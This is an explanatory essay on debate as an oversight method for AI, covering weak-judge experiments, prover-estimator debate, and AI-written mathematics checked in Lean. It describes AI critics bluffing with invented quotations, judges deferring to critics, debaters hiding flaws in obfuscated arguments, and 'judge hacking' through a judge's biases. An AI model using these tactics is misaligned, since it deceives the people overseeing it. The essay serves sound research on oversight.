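In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the judge's verdicts without training any models. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the model that wrote the solution argues for it without a reply. In their version of debate, the critic could agree or disagree with the solution.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's accuracy with debate (percentage points) |
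|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Math | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Math | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Math | +1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 |

The last three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is capable enough, and that how capable it must be depends on the subject, since the gpt-oss judge improved in math but not in code. With so few models tested, this threshold is still only a reasonable hypothesis.

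Even in math, where the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, debate seems only to have avoided the harm caused by one-sided advocacy. On a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, the judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy, and 0.750 when it was given only the solution and no further argument.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, an earlier paper on the code and logic experiments, gives two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked anything. On code, the gpt-oss judge had checked in at least 67% of cases when it heard only from the solver, but in at most 31% once a critic took part. It had started to summarize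 the critic instead. The judges that benefited from debate checked in most cases with or without a critic.

Checking did not make the judges independent of the critic, however. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a critic who is usually right. Deferring to the critic works while the critic is honest, but it gives little protection once training rewards the critic for winning.

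### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Elasky and colleagues measured whether the judge was right, while Arcadia Alignment and the July team were mainly interested in whether the solver was right. The July results show that a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues measured both and found that, with a limit on the critic's objections, neither became less accurate.

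The studies also put very different amounts of pressure on the judge. Elasky and colleagues did no training, so their models could not learn a particular judge's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment chose from at most 20 solutions at a time. In full training, a model can develop habits it would almost never show in 20 attempts.

The judge's ability may explain the mixed results on replies. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the solver added nothing with their normal judge, but helped a good deal when they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. In these debates the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and the solver could use its reply to correct false claims. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could simply agree, so they had no need to bluff, and replies made little difference.

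In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic, but Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic was enough. Perhaps a fixed critic is useful until the solver learns its weaknesses. Testing this would require training the same solver against both kinds of critic for the same length of time.

### Flaws that the critic could not find

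All these experiments used problems whose answers a computer could check, because the researchers needed to measure accuracy. But wrong answers to such problems also tend to have flaws that a good critic can find and a judge can understand. A critic can refute a program with a single input on which it fails. A critic facing an obfuscated argument has good reason to reject the conclusion but can't offer the judge anything so simple. Elasky and colleagues write that the worry about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their kind of debate.

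None of the experiments scored critics on whether they found the faulty step. This matters because a critic can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reasons, as GPT-5.5 did many times in Kong and colleagues' test of AI-written proofs. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge ruled only on the final answer, so even a correctly located error might not decide the debate. For example, a pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 uses an invalid method but still gets the right answer, 1/4. If a critic exposes a mistake like that, the judge may have to solve the whole problem to find out whether the answer is right.

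In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent, even when the critic found the errors. Another possible explanation is that the critic could recognize wrong solutions but not locate their errors. Comparing the critic's objections with errors that experts had marked would help distinguish these explanations.

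In Arcadia Alignment's study, one programming question comes closest to a case where the critic could not locate the flaw. The program was wrong, and the critic flagged its method of searching for the cheapest combination of machines as a possible error. But the program gave the right result in every example the critic worked through, so the critic could object only that the search might fail on some other input. Even its strongest objection did not include a working counterexample. On this question, choosing the objections that most impressed the judge made the solver less accurate.

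One critic struggled to demonstrate this flaw, but that falls far short of showing that the flaw was impossible to find. The critic had no chance to reason privately before writing and worked through its examples by hand. The program had already failed the question's hidden tests, so at least one of those tests contained the counterexample the critic was looking for.

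## A debate protocol in which nobody has to find the flaw

Under the usual rules of debate, a critic who knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw will probably lose. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) proposed an easier job for the critic, who only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The argument's author earns points by showing that one of these estimates is wrong. If neither can tell which part is false, the author has almost nothing to gain.

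### Why the debaters' computing power matters

Theorists describe what a debate can achieve in terms of *complexity classes*, which group problems by how much work it takes to solve them or check their answers. In this table, "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can find the answer quickly |
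| NP | A "yes" answer has a written proof that a computer can check quickly |
| MA | The same as NP, but the check may use random choices and has a small chance of error |
| PSPACE | A computer can find the answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes |
| NEXP | A "yes" answer has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check |

A judge who can only check one AI system's proposed answer is limited to problems in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that each further reply in a debate can extend this range, up to PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) report in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that cross-examination extends it to NEXP. Cross-examination helps because the opponent can ask about any part of an answer that is too long for anyone to read.

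Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who could, for example, count all the primes below any limit. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the limit. For a limit with 100 digits, that is about 10^50 steps, far more than any computer could carry out.

With realistic debaters, who can do only quick calculations, the natural limit on what debate can settle is closer to MA, the class of problems in which a correct "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly, perhaps with a randomized test like the one for prime numbers. Such a debater can be sure of a claim if he has a proof he can check himself, but he can't be relied on to expose a lie if that would take a calculation he can't do.

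### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 paper looked for rules that would work with limited debaters. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest side does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge answers only a small, fixed number of questions, however long the solution is. The simplest version has three stages:

1. Alice writes out every step of her solution.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
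3. The judge checks that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of asking an AI system whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system has to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear faults and combine the rest. Each decision about a study requires human judgment, so having people check them all would take a lot of work. In a doubly-efficient debate, Alice predicts what a human expert would decide in each case, and a person checks only the prediction that Bob disputes.

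Experts sometimes disagree, so another version lets Alice give a probability for each human judgment. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge tests it by asking for the same judgment several times.

If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest side needs about T log T, or about 20 million for a million-step solution, ignoring constant factors. A dishonest opponent can't win reliably even with unlimited computing power, because each step is simple enough for an honest critic to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues translated their main theorem for uncertain human judgments into Lean so a computer could check its proof.

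The drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge. This may be impossible if she relies on a shortcut learned from millions of examples, because a full justification might be as long as everything she learned from.

An obvious way to save work is to write out only the disputed parts in detail. Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps that an AI system can follow, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a million steps, but if Alice writes the 1,000 main steps and explains only the one Bob disputes, she writes 2,000.

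But this brings back the obfuscated argument, because the debaters might both not know which of the 1,000 main steps is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed this problem as future work in their slides when they presented doubly-efficient debate at a machine learning conference in 2024.

### The rules of prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the *prover*, makes the argument, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probabilities. The rules below follow the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

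1. **Opening.** Alice says whether the main claim is true or false. Bob gives the probability that it is true. A computer makes a random draw with that probability, and Alice receives a small payment if the result matches her answer.
2. **Splitting.** Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts, with a rule for working out whether the claim is true from the answers to the parts.
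3. **Estimating.** Bob says how likely each part is to be true. He also says how the parts depend on one another, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. **Checking consistency.** The computer draws an answer for each part from Bob's probabilities and applies Alice's rule. If Bob said the claim had a 30% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the parts make it come out true 80% of the time, Alice gains on average by having said that 30% was too low.
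5. **Choosing.** Alice picks one part, which becomes the next claim. Bob's probability for it stays the same, and the debaters return to stage 2.
6. **Judging.** When a claim is simple enough for a person to judge, Alice says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the judge rules on the claim.

In the last stage, Alice's score depends on how far Bob's probability was from the truth and whether she chose the right direction. Suppose Bob gave a claim a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, Alice gains 0.1 points by saying "too low" and loses 0.1 by saying "too high". If it is false, she gains 0.9 by saying "too high" and loses 0.9 by saying "too low". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Stage 4 is scored in the same way, but with smaller amounts that grow from round to round.

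In the older kind of debate, Bob had to choose which part to attack, so he needed to know where the flaw was. Now Alice chooses the part, and she has to know something about it that Bob's probability doesn't already reflect.

### Ten parts and one hidden falsehood

Suppose Alice argues for a false claim by splitting it into ten parts, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. This is the situation in the argument that RSA-2048 has no factors.

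Bob knows that the main claim is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He gives each part a 10% chance of being false and says that exactly one part is false. These answers are consistent, because in every random draw one part comes out false and so does the main claim. Alice therefore gains nothing from the consistency check.

She now has to pick a part. Suppose she says that Bob's 90% is too low, and the judge can rule on the part immediately. Nine times in ten the part is true and she gains 0.1 points, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average, she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also gives her an average of zero.

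If Alice instead splits the part into ten smaller ones in the same way, Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false, a chance that falls to 0.1% after another split. The judge will almost certainly end up ruling on a true claim. Bob would have lost the older kind of debate this way, but here he loses only the small difference between 99.9% and 100%, and the rare false claim makes up for that on average.

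Bob can do badly if Alice knows more than he does. Suppose she knows that the false part is one of the last two. She can pick any of the other eight, say that Bob's 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 points every time. If Bob also knows that the false part is one of the last two, he will give the other eight parts a probability of 100% and the last two 50% each, and Alice will again gain nothing on average.

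The protocol therefore needs Bob to know whatever Alice knows. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to have the same abilities, for instance because they are copies of one model. He added that Bob might also need access to Alice's private reasoning, and that a very different or stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

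### What the theorem promises

The main theorem has two halves. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice can earn a certain minimum reward. *Soundness* means that Bob can stop a dishonest Alice from earning as much. In symbols, V is Alice's total payment, E[V] is its average, d is the number of times the debaters split a claim, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a number that measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors about the parts:

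- **Completeness:** E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d + 1)
- **Soundness:** E[V] < P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d + 1) + η

Here P means "the probability that", and η (eta) is a margin that Bob can make smaller by doing more computation.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, Alice earns at least 1/256 of a point per debate if she always gives the right answer and argues for it honestly. If she gives the right answer only 60% of the time, Bob can hold her average to about 0.6/256, plus the margin. So Alice earns the most by always telling the truth, as long as Bob keeps the margin small.

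Completeness requires that Alice can answer every part of her argument correctly and that the argument has a stability of ρ, which the next examples explain. If each condition fails on at most a share γ (gamma) of questions, completeness is guaranteed for at least a share 1 − 2γ of them. Soundness requires neither condition, so it still holds if Alice chooses parts that nobody can answer or an argument that depends on tiny differences.

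The theorem concerns average rewards over many questions. The judge can't use it to determine who was right in a particular debate, which may end without anyone finding a flaw. The rewards are meant for training AI systems to give correct answers.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

An argument has a stability parameter of ρ if small errors in the probabilities of its parts can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ times the largest of those errors. If ρ is 4 and each part's probability is off by at most 5 percentage points, the conclusion's probability can be off by at most 20 percentage points.

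Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a majority of drug studies, with a parameter of 4. This fits, for instance, a drug with 30 studies, 20 of which really do show that it works. The drug would lose its majority only if at least five of those 20 were wrong. If each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is at most one, so the chance of five or more is at most one in five.

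A conclusion that needs all of its q parts has a parameter of q. If there are ten parts and Bob gives each a 5% chance of being false, he could claim that no two are ever false together, which makes the chance that some part is false 50%. At the other extreme, if any one of ten separate proofs is enough to establish a theorem, and all ten are correct, the parameter is 1. The theorem is in doubt only when all ten proofs are, so Bob can't doubt it more than he doubts any one of them.

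Stability limits how well Bob can hide a lie by spreading it over several parts. Suppose ρ is 4 and Alice argues honestly for a true claim, to which Bob gives a probability of zero. To stay consistent, he must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about one of the parts. Alice picks that part. After the next split, he must be wrong by at least 6.25 points about one of the new parts, and after the third, by at least about 1.6 points.

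The stakes grow by a factor of four in each round to make up for this:

| Stage at which Bob stops lying | Size of his last false estimate | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Second split | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Third split | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Never, so the judge exposes him | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

Bob loses at least 1/64 of a point wherever he stops. If he had told the truth from the start, he would have given Alice only 1/256 of a point for her correct opening answer.

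### Why delicate but correct arguments fail

Now suppose Alice's honest argument splits each claim into ten parts and needs every part to be true. The stakes still grow by a factor of four. Bob falsely gives the main claim a probability of zero and says exactly one of its ten parts is false, with a 10% chance of it being any given part. After three rounds, he is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points about the claim that reaches the judge.

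Alice then earns 0.001 points for telling the truth, but she would have earned about 0.0039 (1/256) by agreeing with Bob that the true claim was false. Training under these rules would therefore teach her to reject a correct argument.

Bob gives the same probabilities here as he gave honestly when Alice's argument was obfuscated. The rules are lenient with him because he might be right, so he can also doubt a sound argument with little penalty.

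The designers could protect this argument by making the stakes grow tenfold each round, but an honest Alice would then be sure of only 1/10,000 of a point. The argument has just 1,000 parts at the bottom, so in the older kind of debate, a Bob who picked parts at random would find a single flaw once in every 1,000 debates. The new rules would therefore give no stronger a signal than random checking.

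Most mathematical proofs have this form. The protocol can stop Alice from profiting when she claims that RSA-2048 is prime, but that doesn't mean she can profitably present a long, step-by-step proof that it is composite.

Barnes praised the technical work but wrote in reply to the 2025 post that it should not greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples she and Christiano gave in 2020, where the difficulty was rejecting obfuscated arguments without also rejecting honest ones.

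### Making an argument more stable

Alice can sometimes make a delicate argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving use a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable components. Alice gives several pieces of evidence for each basic claim instead of one, and goes with the majority. If three pieces of evidence are each 90% reliable and fail independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

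If all three come from the same faulty instrument, though, they may all be wrong together, and the majority is still only 90% reliable. The protocol can't check whether pieces of evidence are independent. A judge who wrongly believes they are independent may accept a false conclusion, so here the mistake can make the protocol unsafe as well as less useful.

Nobody knows how many honest arguments can be made stable. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with separate lines of evidence. In the puzzle about the ball winding around a pole, a debater could support the right answer both by considering the direction of the string's pull and by asking whether the pull adds energy to the ball. But these arguments aren't completely independent, because both rely on the string pulling at right angles to the ball's motion.

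### What Bob's probabilities cost

Bob has to give a probability for every combination of true and false answers. With ten parts there are 2^10 combinations, or 1,024. With 20 parts there are about a million, and with 30 about a billion. In the paper's proof of soundness, the limit on the size of Bob's computation is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) grows eightfold with each additional part, so going from ten parts to 20 multiplies it by about a billion. This is an upper limit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a cheaper Bob could do as well.

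The number of parts therefore has to stay small. Alice can't put 1,000 pieces of evidence into a single list, because Bob would have to consider 2^1,000 combinations. She can arrange them in three levels of ten, but each level reduces the reward for honesty. With ρ = 4, the minimum reward falls from 1/16 of a point with one level to 1/256 with three. Bob's margin η then has to be well below 1/256, which increases his work again. If η is a tenth of that, 1/η² is about 6.6 million.

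Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them apart from the truth, so he doesn't need to know the right answers. The proof starts with equal probabilities for every combination. If Alice could carry out a test that reveals a difference from the truth, the proof adjusts the probabilities to reduce that difference, and it repeats this until no such test is left.

The proof limits the number of repetitions, and therefore the size of the finished Bob. But nobody can run this process on a hard problem, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. Jacob Pfau, commenting on the 2025 post, asked Barnes whether this made the result too weak to matter in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a Bob who is good enough.

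The theorem also assumes that the judge's rulings at the end are reliable. Another reader asked what would happen if people always thought claims with a negative tone were improbable. Alice could word her claims to exploit this, and Bob would have to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving agreed that a systematic bias could make the whole method unsafe. A debater trained to exploit such a bias would be judge hacking.

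### An error in the main theorem

An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report in a footnote to the July 2026 version. In the acknowledgments, they also credit Lean with exposing gaps in one author's understanding of earlier versions of the proof. Writing parts of a proof in Lean can catch mistakes in those parts, but not in parts that nobody has translated into Lean.

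At least some interested experts had missed the error. Commenters on the June 2025 post discussed what the theorem means and how useful it is, but none reported a mistake in the proof. As with Voevodsky's lemma, people can discuss and build on a result without checking every step.

The definition of stability also changed. The earlier definition fixed an error size, ε (epsilon), and required that if each part's probability was off by less than ε, the conclusion's probability was off by less than ρ × ε, with ρ below 1. The theorem used ρ = 1/2, so an error of ten percentage points in each part could shift the conclusion by at most five. Barnes pointed out that this excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps.

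The newer definition covers errors of every size and allows ρ to be greater than 1, so errors can grow from the parts to the conclusion. But the reward for honesty shrinks as ρ rises. A proof with ten necessary steps now fits the definition, though at ρ = 10 the reward is too small to be of much use.

The two definitions also treat related doubts differently. Suppose 11 sound studies all find that a drug works, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being wrong. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least six studies are wrong is about 0.03%. But suppose Bob instead sees an 18% chance that a shared fault has ruined six of the 11, with every group of six equally likely. Each study still has about a 10% chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least six are wrong is now 600 times as large.

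The earlier definition excluded this case because it required each study's chance of being wrong to stay below ε even after Bob assumed that others were wrong. The newer definition uses only each study's overall chance of being wrong, so it has to allow for the shared fault. As a result, even a unanimous set of studies has a parameter of almost 2.

The change also affects how quickly the stakes rise. Under the earlier rules, with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, the stakes grew 80-fold in each round. Under the newer rules, they grow by a factor of ρ, so an argument with ρ = 4 needs only a fourfold increase.

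### A first test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the 2025 version of the protocol, using multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. One model played the prover and another the estimator. Both started as copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Later runs used Llama models with three and eight billion parameters.

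Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked each final claim several times and went with the majority answer. The researchers trained the estimator to match the judge's answers. They updated it five times as often as the prover because the theory assumes that Bob has time to adapt to Alice's strategy.

Neither model learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities rose and fell without lasting improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and its behavior hardly changed from the original model's. Larger models did no better, although the eight-billion-parameter run took four days.

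A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run suggests some reasons. The prover's parts didn't properly represent the main claim, and the claim that reached the judge had little to do with the one before it. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou say that these results do not refute the protocol. The theorem assumes that the estimator is good enough, honest arguments are stable and the judge is reliable. In the experiment, the estimator's probabilities were poor, the prover's arguments broke down, and the judge's noisy rewards were only weakly related to correctness. So the experiment tested whether small models would satisfy the theorem's assumptions during training, and they didn't. It couldn't show whether honesty wins when the assumptions hold.

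The experiment also didn't test obfuscated arguments. The debates were short, the researchers planted no hidden flaws, and a larger model could supply an answer for each part. Guan and Hou plan to study obfuscation only after the training works on ordinary questions. They suggest checking the judge on claims whose answers are certain, restricting the prover to a few standard kinds of claim, and training the estimator separately before the two models compete.

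They conclude more broadly that the protocol's incentives don't automatically produce strategies that models can learn. The results support this for the models and training method they used. They also argue that scale alone didn't cause the failure, but this is harder to accept, because they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They write in the abstract that the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information. But the prover changed so little in training that it can hardly have learned to exploit anything.

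A better test would need questions on which an honest debater has good reasons that are hard to spell out. Irving wrote in 2025 that most experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too limited to detect obfuscated arguments, and that his team hoped to build sets of questions that could. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and letting only the debaters see the book. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that the book doesn't use, and the honest one would have to explain why that proof is an unlikely choice for a textbook. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence on such a question.

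## Mathematics written by AI and what is left for people to check

Researchers train AI debaters on problems whose answers the researchers already know, so they can always tell which side was right. In October 2026, however, OpenAI gave mathematicians hundreds of arguments for answers to unsolved problems.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 sets of related results on open problems. An unreleased AI model had written most of the material. A month earlier, the same model had produced OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions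 in 63% of the 372 sets and solutions to special cases in another 27%.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results, roughly 156, came with a formal proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, possibly because it counts differently. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs could have problems.

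### Three withdrawals and 14 revisions

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

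More errors could spread in the same way. One 62-page manuscript is meant to settle whether one computer program could decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues were writing. If each of the three papers independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 73%.

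Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

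Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favorite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". An unreadable proof can still be correct, but a critic has to understand it before looking for a flaw.

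Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That would help readers estimate how many of the published proofs are wrong. Suppose the model really solved 335 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong solution to just 1% of the rest. Those 37 wrong results would bring the total to 372, so about one published result in ten would be wrong. If the Lean proofs are all sound, the 37 would be among the roughly 216 results without a Lean proof, and about 17% of those would be wrong.

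### How a proof checker finds a gap

Lean comes with a small program, called the kernel, that checks every inference in a formal proof. The kernel checks line 50,000 the same way it checks line 5, so a bad inference can't escape notice just because the proof is long. A mistake in the kernel could let a bad proof through, but the kernel is short enough for people to study, and other programs can recheck the proof.

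Lean would report an error at the step where the schoolbook proof that 2 = 1 divides by a − b. Lean's rule for canceling a factor from both sides requires a proof that the factor is not zero, and nobody can supply one because a equals b.

Lean also shifts work from the critic to the author. In a debate over whether RSA-2048 is prime, the critic loses if he can't find the range that contains a factor. In Lean, the author would have to prove that each range contains no factor. This is impossible for the range that has one, so the critic can reject the argument without searching for a factor.

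The author could try to get around this by assuming the missing claims. Lean lets people add assumptions, called axioms, and has a keyword, "sorry", that marks a gap to fill later. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) lists both among the things a reader has to look for. Both are easy to find, because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on and will include any gap marked "sorry".

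Computers can now check some proofs that are too long for most people. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, and his argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal version had passed a computer check by 10 November 2026. In September, Anthropic used AI agents to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November its researchers could do the same work in 30 hours.

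Writing a formal proof can also expose errors in accepted mathematics. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is tens of thousands of pages long. It reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The theorem still holds, but readers had either missed these errors or not thought them worth correcting.

### A correct proof of a misleading statement

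The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

In Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, any number divided by zero is zero. This lets people write a division without first proving that the denominator is not zero, but it doesn't let them prove that 2 = 1. If a equals b, dividing both sides of the fourth line of the schoolbook proof by a − b gives 0 = 0, which is true. Cancelling a − b to get a + b = b still requires a proof that a − b is not zero.

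But the convention can make a formal statement misleading. Suppose a company announces a computer-checked proof that a car can travel 100 miles in no time at all. Travel time is distance divided by speed, so the company writes:

```
theorem instant_trip : ∃ speed : ℝ, 100 / speed = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 100⟩
```

The first line is the claim that there is a real number, called "speed", for which 100 divided by the speed is zero. The second line gives the speed as zero and cites the library's rule about dividing by zero. Lean accepts the proof, and every inference in it is correct, but the company has proved only that the formula gives a travel time of zero for a parked car.

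Adding a condition that the speed is greater than zero fixes this. The statement is then false, and Lean will reject any attempt to prove it. A reader who knows the convention can see the problem in a one-line theorem, but may miss it if the division is inside a definition the theorem uses.

A statement can also be empty because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime number greater than 2 ends in 7" is true because no even prime is greater than 2. If a theorem's conditions accidentally contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them.

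People therefore still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, which may be far shorter than the proof. One of OpenAI's results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are connected to the spacing of the prime numbers. The written proof is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. They think this leaves little room for a misleading statement. By 10 October, someone outside OpenAI had rechecked the formal proof, but Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

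Five physicists checked a later result in this way. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists compared the Lean version with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

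They didn't need to understand the proof to judge whether the theorem was true, as long as they read the formal statement correctly. Reading it may have been harder than for the zeta function, because a theory like this probably needs many definitions that few people have used before. OpenAI chose the committee, but the physicists published the formal proof, about a million lines of code, so others can repeat the check. The written proof was still secret when Mint published its report. The result covers only half of the official prize problem.

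### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A correct Lean proof can accompany a faulty written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a short argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The claim is true, but the argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When x is 0, this product equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in Lean and produced a valid proof.

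Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the original argument was sound, which is the danger *FaithSieve* warned of. In another test by Bastounis and colleagues, ChatGPT replaced a correct proof with a different correct one.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI claims that an initially smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth description breaks down, in finite time. One lemma in the written proof bounds the size of one quantity using four extra derivatives (repeated rates of change) of another. The corresponding Lean result needs five, so it proves less. For another estimate, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method.

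Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, has called it "apparently" solved but says the proof still needs checking.

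The mismatch matters most to people who want to use part of the written proof. A mathematician who needs the lemma with four derivatives can't rely on a Lean proof that uses five, and has to check the written argument as if there were no formal version.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. Therefore, no general program can certify every translation in the way that Lean's kernel certifies every inference, although people or AI systems may still translate a particular text correctly.

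### Proofs that people still have to read

More than half of the October results had no formal proof, so mathematicians had to judge them by reading. Other tests from 2026 suggest that this can be difficult.

In February, a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof. They chose ten small theorems from their own unpublished papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them. OpenAI's model produced five proofs that appeared correct. Google's system produced six, although experts disagreed about one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that proofs of such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

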